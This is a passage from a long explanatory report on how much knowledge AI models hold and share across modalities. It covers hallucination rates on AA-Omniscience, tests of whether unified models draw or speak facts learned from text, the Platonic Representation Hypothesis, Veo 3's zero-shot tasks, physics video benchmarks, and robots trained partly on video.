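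In October, Artificial Analysis revised the AA-Omniscience questions and halved their number to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It dropped questions that had become too easy for models, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 67% for Fable 5.1 to 79% for Fable 5.2 probably understates the improvement. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Artificial Analysis published its results for Fable 5.1.

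### What 79% accuracy means

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gives about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, with no warning that they are wrong. It answers the remaining 9 questions partly correctly or does not attempt them.

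Of the 21 questions Fable 5.2 doesn't get right, it answers 12 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 48% a year earlier. The two rates are based on different sets of questions, and the few that Fable 5.2 still misses may be especially deceptive. Still, the rates provide no evidence that Anthropic's models have become better at noticing when they don't know an answer. The models are wrong less often because they know more.

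Google, by contrast, has cut its models' hallucination rate from above 80% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting, the lowest rate on the current list. The three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's can't be higher than about 64. With hardly any wrong answers to subtract, its accuracy can't be much above 66%, which means it leaves at least about a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Some of those answers may be in its weights, since a model that declines whenever it is unsure will also withhold some correct answers.

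A low hallucination rate therefore shows little about how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original version of the test, at 1%. A model that small can reach that rate only by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

When Fable 5.2 took the test, Anthropic's software could send questions flagged by its safety checks to another Claude model. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis saw this in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions. A small part of Fable 5.2's 79% may therefore come from a second model, which matters a little to a forecast about a single model. The 79% is also not a share of all expert knowledge. The team chose questions that earlier models missed, which lowers the score, but it also limited the test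 to English, short exact answers and sources mostly from the US, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

### Strengths in different fields

No model led in every field when the test began. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net scores in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

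The best model from each of the three companies lacked, or couldn't recall, some facts that a rival's model produced, so an ideal combination of the three would have beaten each of them.

These results show which model led in each field, but not whether models know medicine better than law. The current leaderboard's chart colors each field separately, from its lowest score to its highest, so the best model in a hard field looks as green as the best model in an easy one.

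### Knowledge, recall or caution

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers rose by 12 points and the share of wrong answers fell by half, on a set of questions that most models find harder. Better-judged caution can't explain the rise in accuracy, because declining a question never makes the answer correct. The rise isn't just from more guessing either, since the share of wrong answers fell.

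Better recall probably explains some of the gains since GPT-5. WikiProfile shows how much reasoning can improve recall, but GPT-5 was already reasoning at a high setting when it scored 39%, so the step from no reasoning to reasoning can't account for those gains. Extra reasoning also adds little at the top settings, with Fable 5.2 getting 77% right at high and 79% at maximum. Training could still have made stored facts easier to recall in other ways, for example by exposing models to the same fact in question form and in both directions.

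More stored knowledge is the most likely main cause of the gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) noted that, in models with published sizes, accuracy on this test rises with the number of parameters, and Li found the same for rare facts. Companies don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain comes from larger networks. The storage test from WikiProfile would help settle the question. Artificial Analysis drew its questions from source documents, so it could show models the same documents, cut off before the answer, and count how many of the previously missed facts they supply.

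Companies may also be choosing training data with such tests in mind. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a ranking that developers like to lead, and the rate of avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%. The six fields also matter to paying customers. Developers therefore have good reasons to train their models on case law and software manuals, and much less reason to train them on parish registers, so a rise on this test doesn't necessarily mean a similar rise on the rest of the long tail.

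## Whether knowledge learned as text shows up in generated images and speech

Li's rare-fact test, WikiProfile and AA-Omniscience all use written questions and answers. A universal model with a single store of knowledge would also have to use the same facts when it generates images or speech.

### Ten people who don't exist

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a flower that people commonly give on Mother's Day, and it draws a rose instead of a carnation. The model may never have learned the custom, or it may have misinterpreted the request. Or the part that processes text may have identified the right flower without the part that draws being able to use that information. Drawing a carnation wouldn't show that the model used knowledge learned from text either, because it could have copied the pairing from a training photo of carnations with a caption about Mother's Day.

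Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up ten people, each with a gender, age group, hair color, skin color, favorite fruit and favorite flower. Kaelorix, for example, is a blond white boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They wrote 40 questions and answers about each person and trained the language side of several unified models on them, without any pictures. They counted a training run only if the model then answered every written question about the person correctly, so if it failed to draw Kaelorix's favorite fruit, the cause could not be a missing fact.

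The researchers tested whether the model could draw a person, fruit or flower when given the name, and whether it could draw the right person when given a description of their attributes. A separate vision model captioned each picture and compared the caption with the correct answer. A portrait counted as correct only if skin color, hair color, gender and age group all matched.

| Model | Correct from the name | Correct from the attributes | All pictures |
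|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| BLIP3-o | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| BAGEL, reasoning in writing first | 63% | 15% | 44% |

Without written reasoning, the models may have transferred almost no knowledge from text to images. Two of the ten people like apples and two like roses, so a model that drew an apple for every fruit and a rose for every flower would get 20% of the pictures right by luck.

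When BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its success rate at drawing from names rose from 10% to 63%. The percentages fit a test of 30 pictures from names and 20 from attributes, so BAGEL went from 3 correct pictures to 19. That jump is too big to be chance, whereas the four models without reasoning differ by only a few pictures. When drawing from attributes, BAGEL got only 3 of 20 pictures right even with reasoning, and text models have the same trouble with reversed questions.

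BAGEL's design may explain why writing the answer first helps. Like Rho-1, it has one set of weights for understanding and another for generation, joined by shared attention. The text training stored the facts about Kaelorix in the understanding weights. The generation weights had already learned to draw from descriptions, which usually name the thing to draw, so once BAGEL has written "strawberries", it can draw them as usual. Without that word, the generation weights have to get the fruit from the understanding weights' internal representation of "Kaelorix's favorite fruit", which may not contain the fruit yet.

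BLIP3-o can do part of the lookup without writing it out. It passes information to its image generator through a row of extra tokens called queries. When Niu and colleagues decoded the queries into words, the middle ones matched attributes such as "kid", and the last ones increasingly matched "strawberry". The model still got only about 8 of 50 pictures right.

The same team also tested whether models could draw the result of a calculation, such as 3 − 2 erasers. Across these sums and a set of made-up symbol rules, BAGEL succeeded 3% of the time when it drew directly and 51% when it reasoned first. The researchers then took the pictures BAGEL had drawn after reasoning, kept those it judged correct, and trained it to draw them without the reasoning. Its success rate without reasoning on one-step sums rose from 7% to 29%, so training can strengthen the link between understanding and drawing,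 at least for arithmetic. For harder symbol rules, the training had to progress gradually from easy to difficult, because a model trained only on the hard ones learned to draw the same object every time.

These were open models from 2025, and each learned about its invented people during a short period of extra training. Real facts about carnations appear in many texts and captions, so a model has more chances to connect them with pictures.

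### World knowledge in pictures, on WISE

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested real knowledge with 1,000 prompts about culture, time, space and natural science. Most of the prompts don't name what the picture should show. For example, "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" calls for a violin, and a candle in space should have no normal flame because there is no oxygen.

GPT-4o judged each picture from 0 to 2 on three scales: consistency with what the prompt implies, realism and beauty. The final score runs from 0 to 1:

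score = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × beauty) ÷ 2

A perfect photograph of a guitar for the Einstein prompt would get 0 for consistency and 2 for each of the other criteria, for a score of (0 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.3. A mediocre picture of a violin, with 2 for consistency and 1 for each of the others, would score 0.85. A model can therefore average about 0.3 by producing attractive pictures of the wrong things.

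In the original results, FLUX.1-dev scored highest among the models that only make images, at 0.50. The unified models ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, so including a language model did not guarantee a better score. BAGEL scored 0.52, and 0.70 when it reasoned in writing first.

Niu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to say directly what to draw, such as "Carnation" instead of the plant often given on Mother's Day. Janus-Pro-7B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.71, and BAGEL's rose from 0.52 to 0.73, close to its score with its own reasoning. These models could draw many of the right things but had not inferred from the original prompts what to draw.

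Naming the object was often not enough for models to draw it correctly. In a follow-up with a different judge, 60% of the prompts that were difficult at first remained difficult after rewriting (43% for culture and 85% for physics). When asked for galvanized steel in the early stages of corrosion, models often drew ordinary red rust instead of the white deposits that form on zinc.

Newer models do much better. The table's scores under the original protocol come from WISE's appendix, SenseNova-U1's report and *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). Its scores on WISE Verified, an official update, come from *RS-Gen* (2026), which used a Qwen model as the judge, and from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026). The two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

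| Model | Version of WISE | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana (Google) | Original | 0.89 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Original | 0.87 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | Original | 0.80 |
| DeepGen 1.0 (2026) | Original | 0.73 |
| LongCat-Next (2026) | Original | 0.57 |
| NVIDIA's image generator with planning agent (2026) | Verified | 0.89 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Verified | 0.88 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Verified | 0.83 |
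| NVIDIA's image generator alone (2026) | Verified | 0.46 |

NVIDIA's two scores come from the same image generator, which the company built from a 30-billion-parameter language model. On its own, the generator scored 0.46, whatever the language model knew. It scored 0.89 with the agent, in which a larger language model plans the picture, the software can search the web, the generator makes up to four versions, and a vision model picks the best. Much of the knowledge used with the agent comes from outside the generator.

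A score for a finished product, such as Nano Banana Pro, does not show where the knowledge came from. The facts might be stored in the image model's weights, or a language model might have improved the prompt before the image was generated.

WISE is also becoming too easy for the best systems. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), which also tests lettering, symbols and physical consistency, is harder. Nano Banana Pro had the best strict score among the image models tested directly, 23.9 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 33.0. A 32-billion-parameter model made for rewriting prompts brought almost no improvement. OpenAI's language model therefore had knowledge or reasoning that its image model could use only when it was written into the prompt.

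*What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that researchers have done less work on the opposite question, whether learning to make pictures improves a model's understanding. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 models and found that unified models generally did worse at understanding images than the models they were built from. This may be because the two tasks compete for capacity rather than because knowledge fails to transfer, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

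### The same question typed, spoken and shown

Among experiments comparing typed questions with spoken or pictured ones, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in accuracy, in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, an open Alibaba model, on written questions and answers covering 14,267 facts, then asked it the same questions in writing and in synthesized speech. It answered 92% of the written questions correctly and 15% of the spoken ones. When asked for the capital of Kansas, it answered Topeka to the written question and Manhattan, another city in Kansas, to the spoken one.

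Mishearing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Using the model's internal state after a spoken question, the researchers could identify the matching typed question among 600 about half the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. They also trained a small correction to one of the model's internal states, leaving its weights unchanged. This recovered a substantial part of the lost performance on facts that weren't used to train the correction. The answers must already have been in the weights, but spoken questions failed to retrieve them.

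The gap is probably wider here than for ordinary knowledge, because the model was trained on the same typed questions it later had to answer. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared spoken and typed versions of standard tests on four models. All four did worse on speech, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored about 13 points lower on speech on one set of reasoning tasks. But on questions where the sound of the voice matters, it scored 34 points higher with speech than with text alone, partly because of how it formatted its answers. It also picked up information from the sound that a transcript would not contain.

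*Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) gave models the same questions as text, as images and as a mixture of the two. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, scored 90.7 out of 100 for consistency, and the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 78.1. GPT-5-mini read the text in the images correctly 99% of the time, and leaving out the misread questions did not change its consistency score.

Those images mostly test reading, which is different from recognizing the thing itself. In an example from *XModBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro heard a didgeridoo and correctly chose its name from a list, but it did not pick the didgeridoo when the choices were pictures.

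Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5 and several open ones, on questions accompanied by text, sound and video about the same subject. In one example, all three depict a guitar, and the question asks for a fact about guitars. The researchers then replaced one modality with material about something else, such as a barking dog. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing the sound barely changed it. Most models relied more on text than on sound or video, although the three were about equally informative to people, who recognized the subject from each one 93% to 95% of the time.

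Multimodal models use some of the same internal components for different modalities. Some attention components, called retrieval heads, pick out the relevant piece of a long input. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), 69% to 83% of the most active ones were the same whether the answer appeared in speech or on screen. The overlap was lower between spoken digits and objects in natural photographs. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that speech models convert speech into something close to text in their middle layers, and that models that did this more clearly also answered more spoken factual questions correctly.

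But a model whose middle layers are shared across modalities can still give a different answer for each one. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) gave three models the same questions about matched sounds and images, and located the part of the internal state that carries the answer. Shifting that part for only one modality made a model's two answers disagree, while the same shift in both modalities mostly kept them in agreement. So the network produces separate answers from sound and images, and nothing forces them to match.

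Speech output also depends on text. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compared models that generate only speech with models that also write an internal stream of text. The speech-only models produced sequences of sounds that were nearly as natural, but their language was much less plausible. Qwen-Omni's Talker avoids this problem by taking its words from the Thinker.

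### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that vision and language models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. They named the idea after Plato's ideal forms. If networks did come to represent the world in the same way whatever data they learned from, connecting the modalities would be much easier.

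A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and two networks' lists cannot be compared directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighborhoods instead, using 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For a photograph of a lighthouse, a vision model finds the ten most similar photographs. A language model finds the ten captions most similar to the lighthouse's caption. The score is

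agreement = number of pairs in both lists ÷ 10

averaged over all 1,024 pairs. If both lists include the same three items, the lighthouse scores 0.3, and chance alone would give about 0.01. Agreement was higher with more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the largest later test, repeated the measurement with more items to choose from and found much less agreement. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, or about 1.4 shared neighbors out of ten. With 15 million, they scored 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that more than 99% of the neighbors differed. Two vision models kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew.

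A small collection of items hides differences between a vision model and a language model. If it contains only one other car, both models will place it nearest to a given car. With millions of items, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that agreement between the two rises as language models improve, but levels off among recent ones.

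Other researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models converge toward. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity measures for network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, this largely removed the evidence of global convergence but left the similarity between local neighborhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) used a broader method to compare links between items. About 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were between nearest neighbors, and the paper did not establish that the other shared links increased with model size.

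The disagreement is partly about which level of detail counts. Broad categories are enough to help builders connect a vision network to a language model, which earlier researchers did with a single learned linear map, but they are not enough for rare, specific facts, such as the difference between two similar bridges. Even models that group things in exactly the same way may not store the same facts. For example, two models could group the towns of Maine identically while only one had learned when each was founded.

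### What a text bridge loses

BAGEL's reasoning, prompt rewriting and the speech models' middle layers all pass knowledge through text or something close to it. Google does something similar when it captions Gemini Omni's training videos at several levels of detail. Ye, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *MODUS* that text conveys some kinds of knowledge poorly. Their example is a depth map, an image that records the distance to each point in a scene. A system that describes the map in words and then draws a picture from those words loses most of the spatial detail.

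A short text description holds much less spatial detail than even a coarse depth map. "A chair in front of a window", for example, does not give the position of each chair leg. By a rough calculation, a depth map of 32 by 32 points, with 256 possible distances at each, takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 bits. A 100-token description from a vocabulary of 250,000 can carry at most 100 × 18 = 1,800 bits, and ordinary prose carries much less.

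MODUS maps between the modalities directly. Ye and colleagues further trained BAGEL on 29 million examples, each aligning several versions of the same picture, such as depth, edges, object outlines and a caption. The resulting model can convert any of 15 modalities into any other, and it performs about as well as specialist models on various tests. It can also draw an edge sketch from a text prompt and then generate the picture from the sketch, which *MODUS* reports often gives more coherent results than generating the picture in one step.

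Nearly all of MODUS's 15 modalities describe a picture, and none is sound. Its training included matched examples of the connections it had to learn, so MODUS shows that one network can learn direct links between modalities when builders provide paired data. Such pairs are easy to make for photographs and their edges, but nobody has them for most obscure facts.

### One body of knowledge or several

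Current unified models hold several partly linked bodies of knowledge, and written language is the strongest link between them. This weakens the forecast less than it might seem to, because a model can use that link when it draws. BAGEL drew the right picture for most of the invented names without ever having seen the people, so it did not need a second copy of those facts for drawing. It did need to write down the answer first, which takes some time and at most a few hundred tokens. A universal model could do the same for any fact that fits in a sentence, in every modality it can produce.

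The network has to learn the look of corroding zinc or the sound of a failing bearing from pictures and recordings, so a bigger store of text would help little. For this kind of knowledge, the models behave more like a collection of specialists.

Most of the controlled experiments used small open models, and the leading companies' models may share knowledge better between text and other media. A direct test would be to teach a frontier model invented facts through silent video alone, then ask about them in writing. If it answered as well as it does after reading the same facts, that would be good evidence that it stores what it reads and what it watches together.

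## Whether video teaches practical knowledge, in tests of Veo 3

Much practical knowledge, like the sound of a failing bearing, is hard to learn from text. The strongest argument for training one model on every modality is that video and sound may contain practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished in 1949 between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot tell, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers toward the fall, onto a curve that holds the bicycle up. For a given lean, the curve has to be tighter at low speed:

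radius in meters = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tan(lean angle))

A rider leaning 5 degrees at 5 meters per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 meters, and at half that speed the radius is about 7 meters. Cyclists learn to get this right by riding, whether or not they know the formula.

Video of a cyclist shows the handlebars turning in the direction the bike leans, so learning this connection helps a network predict the next frame. But video does not record the push of the rider's hands or the feeling of tipping, so a model could learn how cycling looks without learning anything that would keep a robot upright on a bike.

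### Asking Veo 3 to animate the answer

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the kind of knowledge that video can show in Veo 3, the video generator that Google sold before Gemini Omni. The tests in their paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, were "zero-shot", meaning that the model had not been trained for the tasks and got only an instruction.

Veo generates eight seconds of video from a written instruction and a picture, which becomes the first frame. The researchers therefore had to turn each task into a scene that changes over time. For a maze, the picture shows a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, and the instruction describes the red circle sliding along the white path to the green one. A program then checks whether the circle crossed a wall. To have Veo find the edges in a photograph, the researchers asked for a video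 in which the outlines turn black and everything else fades away.

The researchers testing Veo 3 generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves. Several tasks come close to practical knowledge, such as rolling a burrito, using a tool, working out which objects fit into a backpack, and taking a pile of objects apart in an order that doesn't topple it. The researchers count any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. One properly rolled burrito in twelve would suggest that the movement is represented in the model's weights, but that success rate would be too low for practical work.

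The researchers measured seven other tasks more carefully, which brought the total to 18,384 videos. The table shows four of these tasks, scored on the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the edges in photographs | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for a specialist program |
| Coloring each object separately | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
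| Lining up all the animals in a picture | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every attempt had the same 14% chance of success, the model would still solve 78% of the mazes within ten tries, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. Mazes differ in difficulty, so the real rate for a single try was probably higher. Using the model this way also requires picking out the successful attempt, which a program can do for a maze but not for a video of rolling a burrito.

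Even so, Veo 3 performed much better than Veo 2, which was only about half a year older. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best language model at the time, beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but did worse on 9 × 9 mazes and generally struggled with mazes shown as images. Some problems seem easier to solve by drawing the steps.

A language model may still have helped Veo 3, because Google's service uses one to rewrite each request. The researchers think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry, they found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably work out the answer from the picture alone.

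Veo 3 also failed to show how to fold laundry or to plan how to move a sofa between rooms through a small door. On visual analogies, where the model sees one object change and has to change another in the same way, it handled color and size but scored below chance on reflections and rotations, so it must have learned a wrong habit. Yet it was much better than Veo 2 and Nano Banana at completing a pattern so that the right half mirrors the left. Its scores on that task differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are therefore a lower bound, since a better prompt might have raised them, but a person who understood mirror images would not need the perfect wording.

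### Filming the same experiment twice

The researchers gave examples of Veo 3's grasp of physics but no measurements, because other benchmarks cover it. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the benchmark closest to ordinary experience. It compares generated videos with film of real experiments in mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe toward a rubber duck. The model is given the start of the scene and has to generate the next five seconds.

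The Physics-IQ benchmark has 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles and then repeated, because a real ball never rolls exactly the same way twice. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) is a corrected version that scores a model's video against the natural difference between the two takes. Four measures count equally: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how closely the pixels match.

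Suppose the real ball and the generated ball each pass through 100 patches of the picture, with 50 in common. Together they cover 150 patches, so the overlap is 50 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.33. If the two real takes overlap by 0.66, the model scores 0.33 ÷ 0.66 = 50% on that measure. The maximum score is 100%.

Of the 198 test videos, 69 had wrong or unclear prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated movement from the reference videos and tested six models.

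| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano (NVIDIA) | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video (Pruna AI) | 22.5 | 25.3 |

All six scores are far below the 100 that a second take of the same experiment would get. Some of the shortfall has little to do with physics. Sora 2 often moved the camera, which reduces the overlap even when the ball rolls correctly, though better prompts reduced this problem. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 but only 12.7 when the researchers tested it again in April 2026, so a change in the product can also lower a score. A generated ball might also lose points for taking a different but physically possible path.

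The highest score Rädsch and colleagues found for the original test was 62.6, from a method that uses a second model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, to steer a video generator toward plausible physics. They did not test Veo 3 or Gemini Omni, for which Google reports trouble with complex motion. The scores suggest that video generators have learned roughly where things will move but often get the course of events wrong.

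### The case that models learn only the surface

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that adding modalities to AI models will not produce the understanding that physical tasks require. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can, must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food.

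Spiegel's argument starts with language models. Researchers trained a network only on the written moves of the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal state. Many people took this as evidence that a network can build a model of the world by predicting the next token. Spiegel replies that Othello can be played entirely with symbols on paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor. Later work also found that the Othello network relied partly on rules of thumb that do not hold in every game. Training rewards whatever predicts the next token, so a network will probably learn a shortcut if it is easier to learn than the real structure of the world.

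Spiegel then objects to the way developers combine modalities. Each kind of data usually has its own encoder and decoder, and the shared representation between them leaves out details that the decoders have to supply. The meaning of a concept is then spread over several parts that may not agree. Experiments with sound and images support this point, since the same model can give different answers to the two. He would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, moving and handling objects, so that the modalities merge through interaction with an environment.

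The objection about shortcuts is weaker for video than for text. Spiegel defines a true world model as something that can predict the next state of the physical world from earlier states, and predicting the next frames of a film comes close to that. But video models can take shortcuts too. Veo 3 handles reflections well in one kind of puzzle and struggles with them in another, which looks like the collection of separate shortcuts he describes.

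His conclusion is also narrower than the forecast about human knowledge, because a model could hold most recorded facts and still be unable to untie a knot. His objection matters mainly if "most of human knowledge" includes know-how, and robots are a more direct test of know-how than generated video.

### Robots that learned by watching

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video but does not generate any. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) trained it by hiding parts of each clip. One network turned the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a second network predicted the numbers for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. A video generator has to draw every leaf on a tree, but V-JEPA 2 can leave out the leaves and represent the car driving past.

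The researchers then froze the network and trained another one, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings include the arm's position in each frame, so the new network could learn how a movement changes the scene. To have the robot pick up a cup, the researchers give it a picture of the result. The software uses the network to predict the results of hundreds of possible movements and chooses those that come closest to the picture. The robot makes the first movement, and the process starts again. Each step takes 16 seconds.

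The tests took place in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings. The table compares the system with Octo, a robot controller trained on over a million robot demonstrations and then on the full collection that the 62 hours came from. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
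| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick it up and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better with much less robot data, which is good evidence that watching video taught it something useful for acting. The last row probably looks better than the first because the robot received pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the result. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

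V-JEPA 2 can't express what it has learned in images or words. The researchers had to connect it to a separate language model to get answers to questions about videos. It therefore supports the claim that video teaches practical knowledge, but provides little evidence about whether one network can hold that knowledge and express it in every modality.

NVIDIA's DreamZero is closer to a universal model, and like Rho-1 it produces both video and robot actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built it by training an Alibaba video generator on about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling a robot remotely (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*). DreamZero generates a short video of what should happen next, together with the movements that would bring it about. On ten tasks missing from its robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it got 39.5% of the way to completion on average,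 compared with 16.3% for the best existing robot controller tested.

Partial progress is a generous measure, since DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks on another robot but completed only 22.5% of them. Most of its failures began with errors in the generated video, which the robot then followed accurately, so better video prediction should directly improve the robot's performance.

The NVIDIA team also recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks and trained DreamZero on the video, without any record of their hand movements. Its average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Both figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference, but training on video of another robot in the same way gave a similar gain.

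### How much robot data is still necessary

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues published *RoboJEPA*, which builds on an updated version of Meta's video network. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity, some of it simulated. That is more than a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 had, though it covers 12 kinds of robot instead of one. Given only a picture of the final result, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27%. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing objects, but it had an easier task because it was also given pictures of the stages in between.

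Larger models did better, and some skills appeared only with enough training. In simulation, no model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations could push an object toward a target.

Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a well-known controller that follows written instructions. It picked up and placed objects in 53% of attempts but never lifted one when told to, although picking something up involves lifting it. They suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its robot training data. If so, the controller could make the movement but had not connected it with the word, which is the kind of shallow learning that Spiegel warns about.

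| System | What it learned without robot actions | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts, with pictures of intermediate stages |
| DreamZero (February 2026) | Video training of the generator it was built from | About 500 hours | Got 39.5% of the way through unfamiliar tasks |
| RoboJEPA (October 2026) | Video training of the updated V-JEPA network | 6,692 hours | Picked up and placed objects in 27% of attempts, from one picture |

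Some researchers have trained robots without any robot data. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of models that learn from first-person video, describes EgoZero, which learned seven tasks from people wearing camera glasses and succeeded in 70% of attempts. Each task needed about 20 minutes of filming, so EgoZero learned specific tasks and did not gain general skill from existing video.

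Ordinary footage is harder to use because most of it has no record of movements that a robot could carry out, according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026). Mixing human and robot data helps up to a point. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on a collection of skilled-work footage, reports that one earlier project got better results from two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data than from three hours of robot data. It also reports that another project's performance fell when the share of human data became too high.

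The most careful measurement of what human video adds is *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November. It kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. The videos came with estimates of each hand's position. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted the movements of real and simulated robots.

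Errors in predicting where the wrist would go fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in predicting the wrist's rotation and the fingertips' position did not fall consistently. After further training on a simulated kitchen robot, success rates rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each gain amounts to 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts, which is modest for a hundred times as much video.

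Yuan and colleagues suggest that estimates of hand position from video are too rough to show small finger movements, and that robot hands make contact differently from human ones. Better tracking would fix the first problem, so the result does not prove that fingertip skill is missing from video. But a baker judges dough with the fingertips, and even perfect tracking would not record how hard they press. So far, robots have learned more from video about where to reach than about how to use their fingers.

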